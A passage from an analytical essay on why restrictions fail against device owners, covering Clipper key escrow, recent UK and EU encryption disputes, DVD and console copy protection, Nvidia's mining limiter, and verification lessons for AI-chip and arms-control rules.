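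The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in June 1994, and the scheme's supporters quickly played it down. NIST, the government standards institute that had worked on Clipper with the NSA, replied that the basic design objective "was met" (NIST, 1994). Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate the chip, told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper. According to an article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group, an AT&T spokesman argued that Tessera users could get at the access field but Clipper telephone users could not.

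AT&T had a point about the telephone as it was sold. Blaze chose the card because experimenting on the telephone would have required removing its chip and building his own connection to it. A business executive with a Clipper telephone was unlikely to go to that trouble. But wiretap targets may be very willing to, and someone with the right skills could have built equipment for others. The flaw was therefore serious for the scheme's stated purpose, even if most customers would never have exploited it.

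Blaze used only the interface that the card offered to any programmer, without breaking the chip open or discovering how Skipjack worked. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The tamper-resistant hardware seems to have worked as intended, but the rules it enforced failed.

### Who bought the telephone

AT&T was the only company that ever made a complete product with the escrow system. The best sales figure is a projection in a February 1993 government briefing, which the privacy group EPIC has published. AT&T was expected to produce 9,000 devices for government purchase at about $1,000 each, or $9 million in all. The FBI was paying roughly twice as much for its existing secure telephones, so this was a good price for an agency that already needed them, but it was expensive for anyone else, especially since a customer needed two.

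Private sales are harder to establish. Blaze describes the government's order as an incentive for AT&T to cooperate, which suggests that the company did not expect the public to prefer the new version. If AT&T had sold ten times as many boxes as the government planned to buy, fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 90 million US households would have owned one. If households had then called each other at random, only about one call in a million could have been encrypted. Real buyers would have bought boxes in pairs or for a whole office, but a product like this is of little use until many other people have it.

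In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of respondents opposed Clipper after the pollsters explained it. Specialists asked why anyone should trust a secret cipher from an intelligence agency and how the government would protect a database of everybody's keys.

Foreign customers had even less reason to want Clipper. US law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The government used this as leverage, offering to let companies export Clipper products freely while blocking exports of products it could not decrypt. The offer might have appealed to American manufacturers, but a bank in Frankfurt had no obvious reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by two US agencies. American export law did not stop foreign manufacturers from offering the bank a better product.

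### Encryption without the chip

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that encrypted email and files on ordinary personal computers without key escrow. When news of Blaze's finding reached a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, one member asked whether "some future Nobel prize winner" had discovered that PGP exists. Metzger (1994), a friend of Blaze, replied that the work was "extraordinarily noteworthy", though he was not sure how practical it was.

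Someone who used Blaze's discovery got strong encryption that the police could not read, but anyone with a computer could already get that from PGP without buying a Clipper device. PGP did not encrypt telephone calls, but in 1995 Zimmermann released a program that did, using a personal computer and a modem. Blaze also argues that by the 1990s software could often provide encryption at almost no extra cost per user, while Clipper made it expensive by requiring a special chip.

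Weak sales alone do not prove that customers bought other encryption instead, though. NIST observed in its reply to Blaze that most Americans had minimal privacy protection on their telephones, so most of them were not buying any encryption for their calls. Comparing sales of the same device with and without escrow would help show whether escrow put buyers off. AT&T had made both versions, but it recalled the one without escrow, which quickly disappeared from the market, so the two never competed.

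Later events suggest that the flaw Blaze found was not the decisive problem. For several years after Clipper, the government proposed other forms of escrow, which it came to call "key recovery". These schemes did not have the flaw, but they also failed, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules so that mass-market products could use strong encryption without a special licence. Blaze's finding may have damaged the reputation of the later proposals, but they had many other problems.

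By then, eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, had argued more generally in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) that nobody knew how to build an escrow system securely on the scale the government wanted. A largely overlapping group argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that government access would make systems more complicated, and so less secure, and would concentrate keys where attackers could steal them.

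### Did owners break escrow, or did they not need it?

The evidence favours the second answer. Clipper had few known customers before Blaze published, and the people it was meant to catch could use other encryption. Blaze believes that escrow would probably have failed even if the mechanism had been sound. Although he was a critic of the scheme, his opinion deserves some weight because it plays down the importance of his own discovery.

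If owners had broken escrow, Clipper would be good evidence for the usual explanation, that a restriction fails because the person it restricts has the device. In that case, a more carefully engineered chip might have worked. Copy protection provides much more evidence about this explanation, because it depends on keys hidden inside a device that its owner controls.

People could get strong encryption from an ordinary computer instead of using the Clipper chip. If they did not need the chip, even a perfect one would have failed. A nuclear tester has no such alternative, because every underground bomb disturbs the rock. On this reading, Clipper's failure supports the claim that computation is hard to restrict, but gives little evidence about whether people can defeat a lock they cannot easily avoid.

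Clipper was voluntary, which limits this conclusion. The government never banned other encryption within the United States, so people could legally avoid escrow. This is partly why the flaw Blaze found was unimportant. Under a ban, it would have mattered far more, because a PGP user would have stood out, while someone with a doctored Clipper device would have appeared to be obeying the law until the police tried to listen.

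For a while the police seemed to manage without escrow. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, in which encryption came up in six of 3,194 wiretaps and never prevented the police from getting the evidence. Investigators could usually find an unencrypted copy, or the key, on some computer they could reach. Messaging services and telephones have since begun to encrypt much more by default, and governments have returned to the subject.

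### The British orders to Apple

Governments now direct their demands at companies that store and carry data rather than at chip makers. Many of these demands concern end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices have the keys, so the company cannot read the data.

Apple keeps a copy of the keys for most data in iCloud, its online storage service, by default. This lets customers recover their data after losing a phone, and it lets Apple decrypt the data when it receives a lawful request. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, leaves the keys with the user alone. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal* explains that if police bring a warrant for such an account, Apple can truthfully reply that it is unable to help.

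Around the start of 2025 the British government secretly sent Apple a technical capability notice, an order under a 2016 law that can require a company to remove encryption it has applied. The notice obliges the company to be able to carry out a warrant, but does not itself authorise surveillance. A court filing later showed that the government had sought access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in the UK.

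The government dropped the order after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, then issued another that covers only British users. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates the second notice to July 2026, but Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report of it. Apple has challenged the government's powers again.

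On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had wanted to neither confirm nor deny it. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the trial is not expected before 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that British customers still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, but that iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in the UK.

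### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online, which opponents call "Chat Control". Under the original text, authorities could order a messaging service to scan its users' messages for abuse material, even if the service used end-to-end encryption. Since the company cannot read such messages in transit, one way to comply is client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's own device before encrypting it. This does not require key escrow, but it would again make a device work against its user's wishes.

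The European Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from these orders in its 2023 negotiating position. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning altogether (Mondaq, *Chat Control*). The rule now in force is temporary and only lets companies scan voluntarily. It lapsed in April 2026 after the Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306, and the Council reinstated it in July until April 2028.

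Negotiations on the permanent law were close to a deadline in early December 2026. On 1 December, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026) reported that negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law. The next day, the German news site netzpolitik.org described a leaked proposal from Ireland, the current chair, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, and more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter against the plans (*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

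Supporters of the law want a quick agreement for a different reason. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, told the Irish government that "children’s safety online is at risk" without one. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but the Parliament still wants to limit scanning to particular suspects and require a judge's approval. After more than four years, the proposal has not given any EU government a general power to have encrypted messages scanned.

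### Have app stores and cloud services closed the way round?

In 1994 a computer owner could install PGP without any company's approval. Today many people get their software from an app store and keep their data on a company's servers. Governments can now pressure the companies that run these services.

In Britain, Apple removed a form of encryption for the whole country without changing anyone's hardware. Even an excellent programmer cannot switch on a service that Apple has stopped offering. iPhone owners there can still keep their backups at home or choose another service, but most probably won't bother, and Apple will still be able to decrypt their data.

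Cloud storage has also led customers to accept something close to escrow. The spare copy of a Clipper buyer's key existed only for the police and did nothing for the buyer. Under Apple's default setting, the company holds a key that lets customers recover their photographs when they lose a phone. This helps the police too, but customers don't keep the setting for that reason. The objection that a large collection of keys attracts thieves applies to both systems.

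App stores are a second point of control. In 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp from its Chinese store after an order from the Chinese government. The European proposal on child abuse would also require app store operators to assess and reduce risks on their services. techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026) describes a separate EU proposal of September 2026, under which app stores and operating systems would be expected to support age limits for social media, games and AI chatbots. Neither proposal would forbid encryption, but a government that can decide which programs a store may offer could make unapproved ones much harder to find.

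But the same stores have also made encryption far easier to use than it was in Clipper's time. PGP required patience and some technical knowledge, while WhatsApp automatically encrypts messages end to end for billions of people. A government that wanted escrow today would have to take away protection that people already use, whereas Clipper offered them something new in 1993.

The substitution argument has therefore weakened for stored data and for people who accept the default settings. It still holds for a determined minority with general-purpose computers, who can run software that no store has approved. Pressure on a few companies may give the police access to many ordinary backups, but the criminals and spies whom Clipper's designers had in mind are among the people most likely to use something else.

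## Why does copy protection fail against people who own the device?

Copy protection is a better test than the Clipper chip of whether a lock can hold against the device's owner, because people who buy an encrypted film cannot ignore the encryption the way telephone users could ignore the chip. Most of these locks have failed, because a player needs the key to show the film and because one person who gets past the lock can share the result with everyone. A few have lasted for years, mainly where the company kept part of the system on its own computers or where owners had little reason to attack it.

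### The key inside the player

Encryption normally protects two people from a third. For example, a bank and its customer share a key that a thief listening on the line does not have. Copy protection involves only the studio and the customer. The studio wants the customer to watch the film but not copy it, so it has to send the film to the person it is trying to stop.

A disc player reads the encrypted film from the disc, decrypts it with a key stored in the player, and sends ordinary pictures and sound to the screen. Both the key and the decrypted film therefore exist inside a machine that the customer owns, and either is enough to make a copy. Designers can hide the key in a chip or disguise it in a program, but they cannot leave it out, because the player needs it to show the film.

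According to Doctorow, a company that encrypts a file must also prevent customers from saving the decrypted version and from finding the key. If some customers succeed anyway, the company must stop them from sharing the file, publishing the key and explaining how they did it. Engineers can't prevent this by improving the player, so the industry sought legal restrictions through the 1996 copyright treaty. Doctorow observed that copying only got easier afterwards.

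### Why one success is enough

Once one person decrypts a film, anyone can copy the file for almost nothing, whereas picking a lock opens only one house. Starting from one copy, if everyone who had the film gave a copy to another person each day, the number of copies would double daily and pass a million in 20 days. Even if breaking the protection took $100,000 worth of an expert's time, that would be ten cents for each of a million viewers.

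*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, developed this argument. It used "darknet", which now usually means hidden websites, for every means of passing on files without permission, from internet services to a disc copied for a friend. The paper assumed that some users will always get a popular work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. It is plausible for a work with millions of buyers, because even if each has only a tiny chance of success, at least one is likely to succeed. A film can also leak before the studio has encrypted it.

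Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology blog, summed up the consequence as "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues used a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", for a more serious failure. Someone who copies one film releases only that film, but if the method works on every player of the same type, other people can use it to release every film those players can show.

Biddle and colleagues reasoned that even weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. If people could copy instantly from anyone in the world, they thought, even sophisticated protection would achieve nothing. Until the mid-1990s people mostly passed floppy disks and cassettes around by hand, and a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. By 1998 they were downloading music from central internet servers, and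 in 1999 Napster let them take it directly from each other's computers.

Copyright owners were more successful at finding this sharing than at preventing it. They closed the central servers by threatening the universities and companies that hosted them. Napster stored no music, but it ran a searchable index of its users' music, and the courts made it police that index until most users left. Later networks had no central index, but their users were not anonymous, so lawyers could trace people who offered large collections. Biddle and colleagues expected sharing among friends to continue because outsiders would find it very hard to observe. A copyright owner could therefore detect someone who offered songs to strangers, but probably not a student who copied a disc for a roommate.

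Biddle and colleagues also considered fingerprinting, in which the seller hides the buyer's identity in each copy. The buyer can use the copy freely, but if it appears online, the seller can trace it to the buyer. The seller keeps the means of reading the mark, so the buyer's machine contains no secret, and a buyer who tries to remove the mark can't be sure it is gone. They thought fingerprinting had fewer technical problems than making devices refuse marked files, and they left open whether it would deter people. Readings could be wrong and there was no legal precedent for using them as evidence, but buyers might feel uneasy about sharing a copy that could identify them.

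### DVD and Blu-ray

The DVD went on sale in late 1996 with an encryption system that every player supported. In October 1999 a program that removed the encryption appeared on the internet. Copies spread through websites and newsgroups, and people printed the code on T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools. The studios could not replace the system without making millions of existing players useless.

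The designers of the next system, for HD DVD and Blu-ray, prepared for a similar break. If an outsider obtained a player's key, the system's administrators could cancel it, and new discs would no longer work with that key. The first players went on sale in 2006, and by the end of that year someone had decrypted HD DVD films. Blu-ray films followed in early 2007. The administrators cancelled the exposed keys that April, but within weeks people were copying the new discs too. Cancelling a key also did not affect discs already in the shops or films already online.

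How long copy protection lasts depends partly on how much people want what it protects. The DVD's encryption lasted about three years and its better-designed successor less than one, but this doesn't mean the DVD's encryption was stronger. Biddle and colleagues note that it was broken very soon after people had the storage, compression and internet connections to share films, so for much of those three years there was little point in breaking it.

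The DVD sold far better than the industry had expected, even though its copy protection was broken. Biddle and colleagues compare it with DivX, a rental scheme whose protected discs failed commercially because of their cost, their terms and the competition. They argue that sellers should compete with free copies on convenience and price, because a song with restrictions is less useful to a customer than the same song without them. A studio can tolerate much copying if enough people still pay, but a government trying to prevent a single dangerous act cannot tolerate even one failure.

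### A computer that refuses one program

Doctorow's claim that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except one applies to more than films. A spreadsheet program, for example, is only a set of instructions, and the machine carries out the same basic operations for every other program. He thinks legislators miss this because they regard a program as a feature, like a hands-free phone in a car, which makes it sound reasonable to ask for a computer without a particular program.

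A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 supports part of his claim. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program computes a particular thing. Programmers can write the same calculation in endlessly many ways, some of which look nothing alike. A designer can still recognise many unwanted programs, but a filter will either miss some or block some harmless ones.

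The alternative is a computer that runs only programs its maker has approved. Game consoles work this way, but their owners don't have a general-purpose computer in practice. Such restrictions rely on software that overrides the owner, which Doctorow objects to. His best-known example is a hidden program that Sony put on six million music CDs. It installed itself on customers' computers, stopped programs that tried to read the songs, and concealed its own presence.

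### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its graphics cards perform poorly on one particular calculation. This is the closest precedent for a restriction on AI chips, because Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs, the same kind of chip that graphics cards use to do many simple calculations at once.

The calculation was mining for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people whose computers helped confirm its transactions. The computers competed to find a number that gave an acceptable result when run through a fixed formula. A graphics card that could try more numbers per second, and so had a higher hash rate, earned more money. Miners were buying so many cards that people who wanted them for games struggled to find any.

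In February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver software for its new RTX 3060 graphics card would look for specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. It also launched separate mining cards with no display output. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software had to authenticate one another.

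The day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that a YouTuber had tested an early card on other cryptocurrencies, which the limiter did not recognise, and found that it mined them at full speed. The best two earned about $6.50 a day. At its list price of $329, the card would have paid for itself in about 50 days, though shops often charged more. A broader limiter might have caught these currencies, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that mining can look like machine learning, cryptography and other legitimate work. Nvidia could therefore miss some mining or slow down customers who were not mining.

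Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 lasted less than three weeks. In March 2021 Nvidia released a driver to developers and Windows testers that lacked part of the limiting code, and owners who installed it could mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had included code for internal use by accident, and withdrew the driver. But as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date, so people could keep using and sharing it. Replying to a reader, Smith called the release "a mistake that they can never undo". The damage was only partial, because some other checks still worked and the driver did not run on Linux, which large miners preferred.

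Nvidia tried again with newly made cards. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards with the limiter would ship from late May 2021, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" to inform buyers. Cards already sold were unaffected. By August mining software had restored about 70 per cent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, said it had removed the whole limit on some cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Independent testers confirmed this for the RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from at most 88 million guesses a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Two newer models had a revised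 limiter, and NiceHash soon announced that it had undone 90 per cent of that as well.

The limiter still reduced miners' output. A card bought in late May 2021 would have mined Ethereum at half speed until August and at about 70 per cent of full speed until the following May, producing roughly a third less over those eleven months than an unrestricted card could have. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. The second version of the limiter therefore worked at least partly for more than eleven of the nearly sixteen months in which it had a purpose.

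It is unknown whether the limiter put more cards in gamers' hands. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia told investors that nearly all its desktop gaming cards of that generation shipped with the limiter, but that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand. A driver could recognise mining on one card, but Nvidia did not know how many cards miners were buying. In October 2022, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

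The owner's possession of the card explains only part of this history. Miners needed no skill to benefit from Nvidia's own driver, and in early 2022 a hacking group threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met the group's demands. Rohlf expects state-backed attackers to target the source code and the engineers' computers as well as the chips. When a maker can sign new software for millions of devices, a mistake or a theft at the company can unlock them.

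An AI chip would also have to recognise more than one fixed formula. Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target for Nvidia because every miner had to follow the same published rules or earn nothing. AI developers change their methods constantly and don't have to do their calculations in a recognisable way.

### Consoles and streaming services

Some restrictions have lasted much longer. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and nobody sold a device for playing copied games on it until August 2010. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went about a decade without a public break that let owners play copied games. But Nintendo's Switch lasted only about a year before researchers published a serious flaw in 2018, which Nintendo could fix only in newly made consoles.

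Consoles are easier to protect against copying than personal computers because one company designs both the chip and the software, and the console runs only programs the company has signed. The company can also refuse to let an altered console play online, so an owner who defeats the protection may lose much of what made the console worth buying.

Weak motives may have protected the Xbox One as much as good engineering did. Sony let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3 until April 2010, and a device for playing copied games went on sale four months after it removed the option. From 2016 Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate mode, and many of the console's games also came out on personal computers, so hobbyists and people who wanted free games both had easier options than breaking its protection. The Xbox One's record is impressive, but it does not show whether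 the protection would have withstood a government's attempt to break it.

Streaming services check for payment on their own servers, which customers cannot modify, and do not send the film to anyone who has not paid. This does not protect the film once it reaches a paying customer. Biddle and colleagues saw the same limit in cable and satellite television, where customers could not watch channels they had not paid for but could record and share the ones they had. Copies of new series still appear on pirate sites soon after release, because a subscriber's device has to show the episodes.

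Online games are better protected when much of the game runs on the company's server. A player can copy the program on his own computer, but the copy is of little use if the server rejects its connection. The server has to keep doing work that the player cannot do himself, rather than checking a password once and sending him the whole game.

Biddle and colleagues estimated that a television company's exposure to piracy grows in proportion to the number of customers who share a key. A satellite company that broadcasts one key to millions of homes therefore risks far more from a single leak than a company that can give separate keys to small groups.

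### Locks that hold no secret

Some proposals for AI chips avoid the DVD's central weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a scheme in which a licence provider signs each licence with a private key that never leaves its premises. The chip contains only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an owner would gain nothing by extracting it. Attestation, however, still requires a secret key in the chip to sign statements. The chip could also measure how much work it had done, for example by counting clock cycles. Unlike Nvidia's limiter, it would not have to recognise what the work was for.

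The chip would still have to refuse to work without a licence while in its owner's possession. Biddle and colleagues judged a similar problem, tying a program to one computer, to be easier than protecting a film, because the lock has to resist tampering but does not have to hide a secret. But they noted that people had broken every such system in use at the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* calls for more research into how owners might get around limits on a chip's speed and how to resist such attempts.

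AI chips have another advantage over films because nobody can copy computing power. A developer who needs 10,000 unlocked chips has to unlock all 10,000. This helps only if each chip is expensive to unlock. If a chip costs $30,000 and unlocking it costs another $1,000, the developer would pay $10 million on top of $300 million, or about 3 per cent more, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford the chips.

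The buyers of AI chips are different as well. Biddle and colleagues thought that goods sold to companies were less at risk than goods sold to the public, because companies mostly try to obey the law and watch their own networks. Their argument that somebody will always break the protection concerned mass-market products, with thousands or millions of nearly anonymous customers. Large AI data centres have far fewer owners, and most would have much to lose by tampering with their chips. The few willing to tamper, though, might have far better laboratories than any film pirate.

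Copy protection can be useful even if it eventually fails. Biddle and colleagues found that it typically lasted for months to years, though mostly on works that few people wanted to copy. A games publisher that makes half its sales in the first three months can benefit from protection that lasts that long. An AI chip also loses value as faster ones replace it, so two years of protection might cover much of its useful life. But training a large model can take only weeks or months, and once a developer has trained one on unlocked chips, anyone who obtains the model file can copy it as easily as a film.

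## What explains the difference, and does the explanation survive counterexamples?

A popular short answer is that explosions obey the laws of physics, while anyone can rewrite software. But biological weapons are as physical as nuclear ones, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectors and failed to stop the Soviet Union from secretly developing them. The Xbox One, on the other hand, restricts computation, and its protection against copied games lasted about a decade. Six properties of an act and the rule against it explain the record better:

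- Trace: does the act produce a physical signature that the person doing it cannot suppress?
- Distinctiveness: does this signature differ from those of permitted acts?
- Custody: who controls the device that measures the act or enforces the rule?
- Spread: if one person defeats the rule, can everyone else then do so cheaply?
- Substitutes: can people get the same result from something the rule does not restrict?
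- Tolerance: does the rule still serve its purpose if small violations go unnoticed?

### Traces and what they reveal

During the Cold War the United States photographed Soviet missile bases from satellites and intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its makers during a test flight. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares how easily the Soviet Union could interfere with each. To stop the photography, it had to attack the satellites or rely on camouflage, which was elaborate and often unreliable. Telemetry was easy to encrypt, and the Soviet Union began doing so in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could pick up. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 came with an understanding that each side could encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification. The two governments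 never agreed on what encryption this allowed, and in January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the understanding.

The most reliable traces of an act come from whatever makes it worth doing. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground because it releases so much energy, which is also what makes the bomb a weapon. Decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, only weakens the seismic waves. Missile telemetry is also physical, but it is a less reliable trace because the missile flies just as well if nobody else can read its radio signals. Copying a film leaves no distinctive physical trace, since the computer uses about as much electricity as it would for any other small task.

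Even if an activity leaves a trace that nobody can hide, the trace may not show what the activity is. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined attempts to control 24 kinds of weapons technology and found that much depended on "distinguishability", or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. They looked at what a technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon.

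Long-range missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets in the early 1960s but became easy to distinguish within about ten years. By 1962 US intelligence had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles. The Americans therefore wanted extensive inspections of both missile and space sites when the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

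*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead attributes the same change to better satellites. The 1962 estimate is evidence against this as a full explanation, because American analysts could already find the launch sites but could not tell what the rockets were for. But counting the silos required good satellites, so both changes probably mattered.

Negotiators can sometimes make a trace better evidence of a violation by broadening the rule. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones such as blasting a canal, so the verifier does not have to establish an explosion's purpose. A ban on weapons tests alone would have let a state claim that its explosions were for engineering. Similarly, if a rule covers every AI training run above a certain size, the verifier has to measure a run's size but does not have to determine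 its purpose.

### A million devices and six tests

The owner of a DVD player can experiment on it in private for years, whereas a country testing nuclear weapons has no access to a seismometer in Norway. Who controls the device matters more than where it is. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors, who took their orders from Washington, lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left in case it carried a banned missile.

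Custody gives an owner the chance to break a lock, while spread determines how much harm a break does. Suppose a company sells a million devices, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance that its owner will break the protection. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one owner succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

or 99.995 per cent. On average about ten owners will succeed. If each of them could unlock only their own device, the other 999,990 would still be working as the company intended, and it would have little to worry about. But if the devices protect a film, one of those ten can give it to everybody. To keep the chance of any break below 5 per cent, the company would have to reduce each owner's chance to about 1 in 20 million.

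Now suppose that a state carries out six secret nuclear tests, and that monitors have only a 30 per cent chance of detecting each one. The probability that they detect at least one is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88,

or 88 per cent. A fairly poor detector thus becomes quite a good one against a state that needs several tests. One successful break is enough to release a film, and one detection is enough to expose a testing programme, so repetition helps the pirate and hurts the tester.

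Both calculations assume independence, and they favour this argument less without it. If all million devices have the same design, perhaps either everybody can break them or nobody can, and in that extreme case the chance of a break is the same for a million devices as for one. Secret tests may also succeed or fail together, because a state that finds a good place to hide one explosion could use it again. If concealment either works for all six tests or fails for all six, the chance of catching the state falls back to 30 per cent. However, a recording of an earlier test makes a later one at the same site easier to recognise. The real figure for six tests is hard to know, but a state that needs only one is clearly in a much better position than one that needs several.

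The number of devices matters too. If there are a thousand devices instead of a million, and each still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken is only about 1 per cent. Having few owners therefore helps, but it helps less if each owner is a government with a much better chance of breaking its device.

### Universality and substitutes

A general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory, a property called universality. An emulator, for example, lets a laptop play games written for an old console by carrying out the console's instructions in software. A restriction built into one machine therefore achieves little if people can run the same program on another. People who did not want a Clipper chip could encrypt their messages on an ordinary computer.

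Universality does not guarantee speed, however, so the more computing a forbidden act requires, the worse an ordinary computer is as a substitute. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that occupies 10,000 H100s for about a month would take a single H100 about 800 years. The single chip could in principle do the same calculation, but it is not a practical substitute. Encrypting a message takes a computer a fraction of a second, so almost any machine will do.

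A full nuclear test requires a nuclear explosion, but a state can sometimes build a working weapon without testing it. The United States had not tested the design of its uranium bomb in a full explosion before dropping it on Hiroshima. Even if monitoring shows that a state has not tested a weapon, the state may still have one.

Substitutes do not always hurt the rule-maker. The Xbox One's protection probably lasted partly because owners had easier ways to get what they wanted, and Microsoft only needed to prevent copying on its own console. By contrast, a government that wants nobody to have unbreakable encryption fails if people can get it from any source.

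### What Rice's theorem rules out

Because of Rice's theorem, no checker can sort every possible program into permitted and forbidden without mistakes. Rice (1953) stated the result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive" in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always tell whether a program will display a certain forbidden picture. A harmless program might search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Someone could hide its output and add an instruction to display the picture when the search stops. The new program would display the picture only if such a number exists, so a perfect checker would have to settle a question that mathematicians first asked in 1742. Anyone could change any other program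 in the same way, so a perfect checker could also predict whether any program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If one existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, including programs written to confuse it. Antivirus software still recognises many particular programs, and consoles avoid the problem by running only approved ones. Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining could recognise the mining well enough. It failed because people found ways to stop it from acting on what it recognised, which Rice's theorem does not explain.

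The theorem also does not rule out measuring a computer while it runs. A meter can record how much electricity a machine uses without anyone having to predict what the program will do next, and a counter can stop a machine after a fixed number of operations. In theory, a compute threshold is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on one type of program.

Rice's theorem is thus a weaker explanation for the historical difference than it may seem. An inspector who reads a program to find out what it does faces the same limit as a chip that has to determine whether to block it. The inspector has an advantage only if he can wait and observe what the program does, because a restriction usually has to take effect before the forbidden act.

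### How much cheating a rule can survive

Between the world wars, the great powers limited the size and total tonnage of their large warships without inspecting each other's shipyards. Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers could easily discover a battleship because it took years to build, usually in the open. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty considered these marginal because it would readily notice a large excess. The treaties did not require perfect monitoring, since a slightly heavier ship could not change the balance of power.

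A limit of zero is harder to police than a limit of a hundred. One extra nuclear weapon makes little difference if a state may have a hundred, but a great deal if it is supposed to have none. Key escrow was close to a limit of zero because its main targets were the people most likely to avoid it. Copy protection is further from that limit because film studios can tolerate a good deal of copying.

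How much cheating to tolerate under a test ban was a political judgement. Daley, drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, notes that opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater using decoupling, while supporters pointed to the practical difficulties of decoupling and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training, where opponents could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

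### Biological weapons

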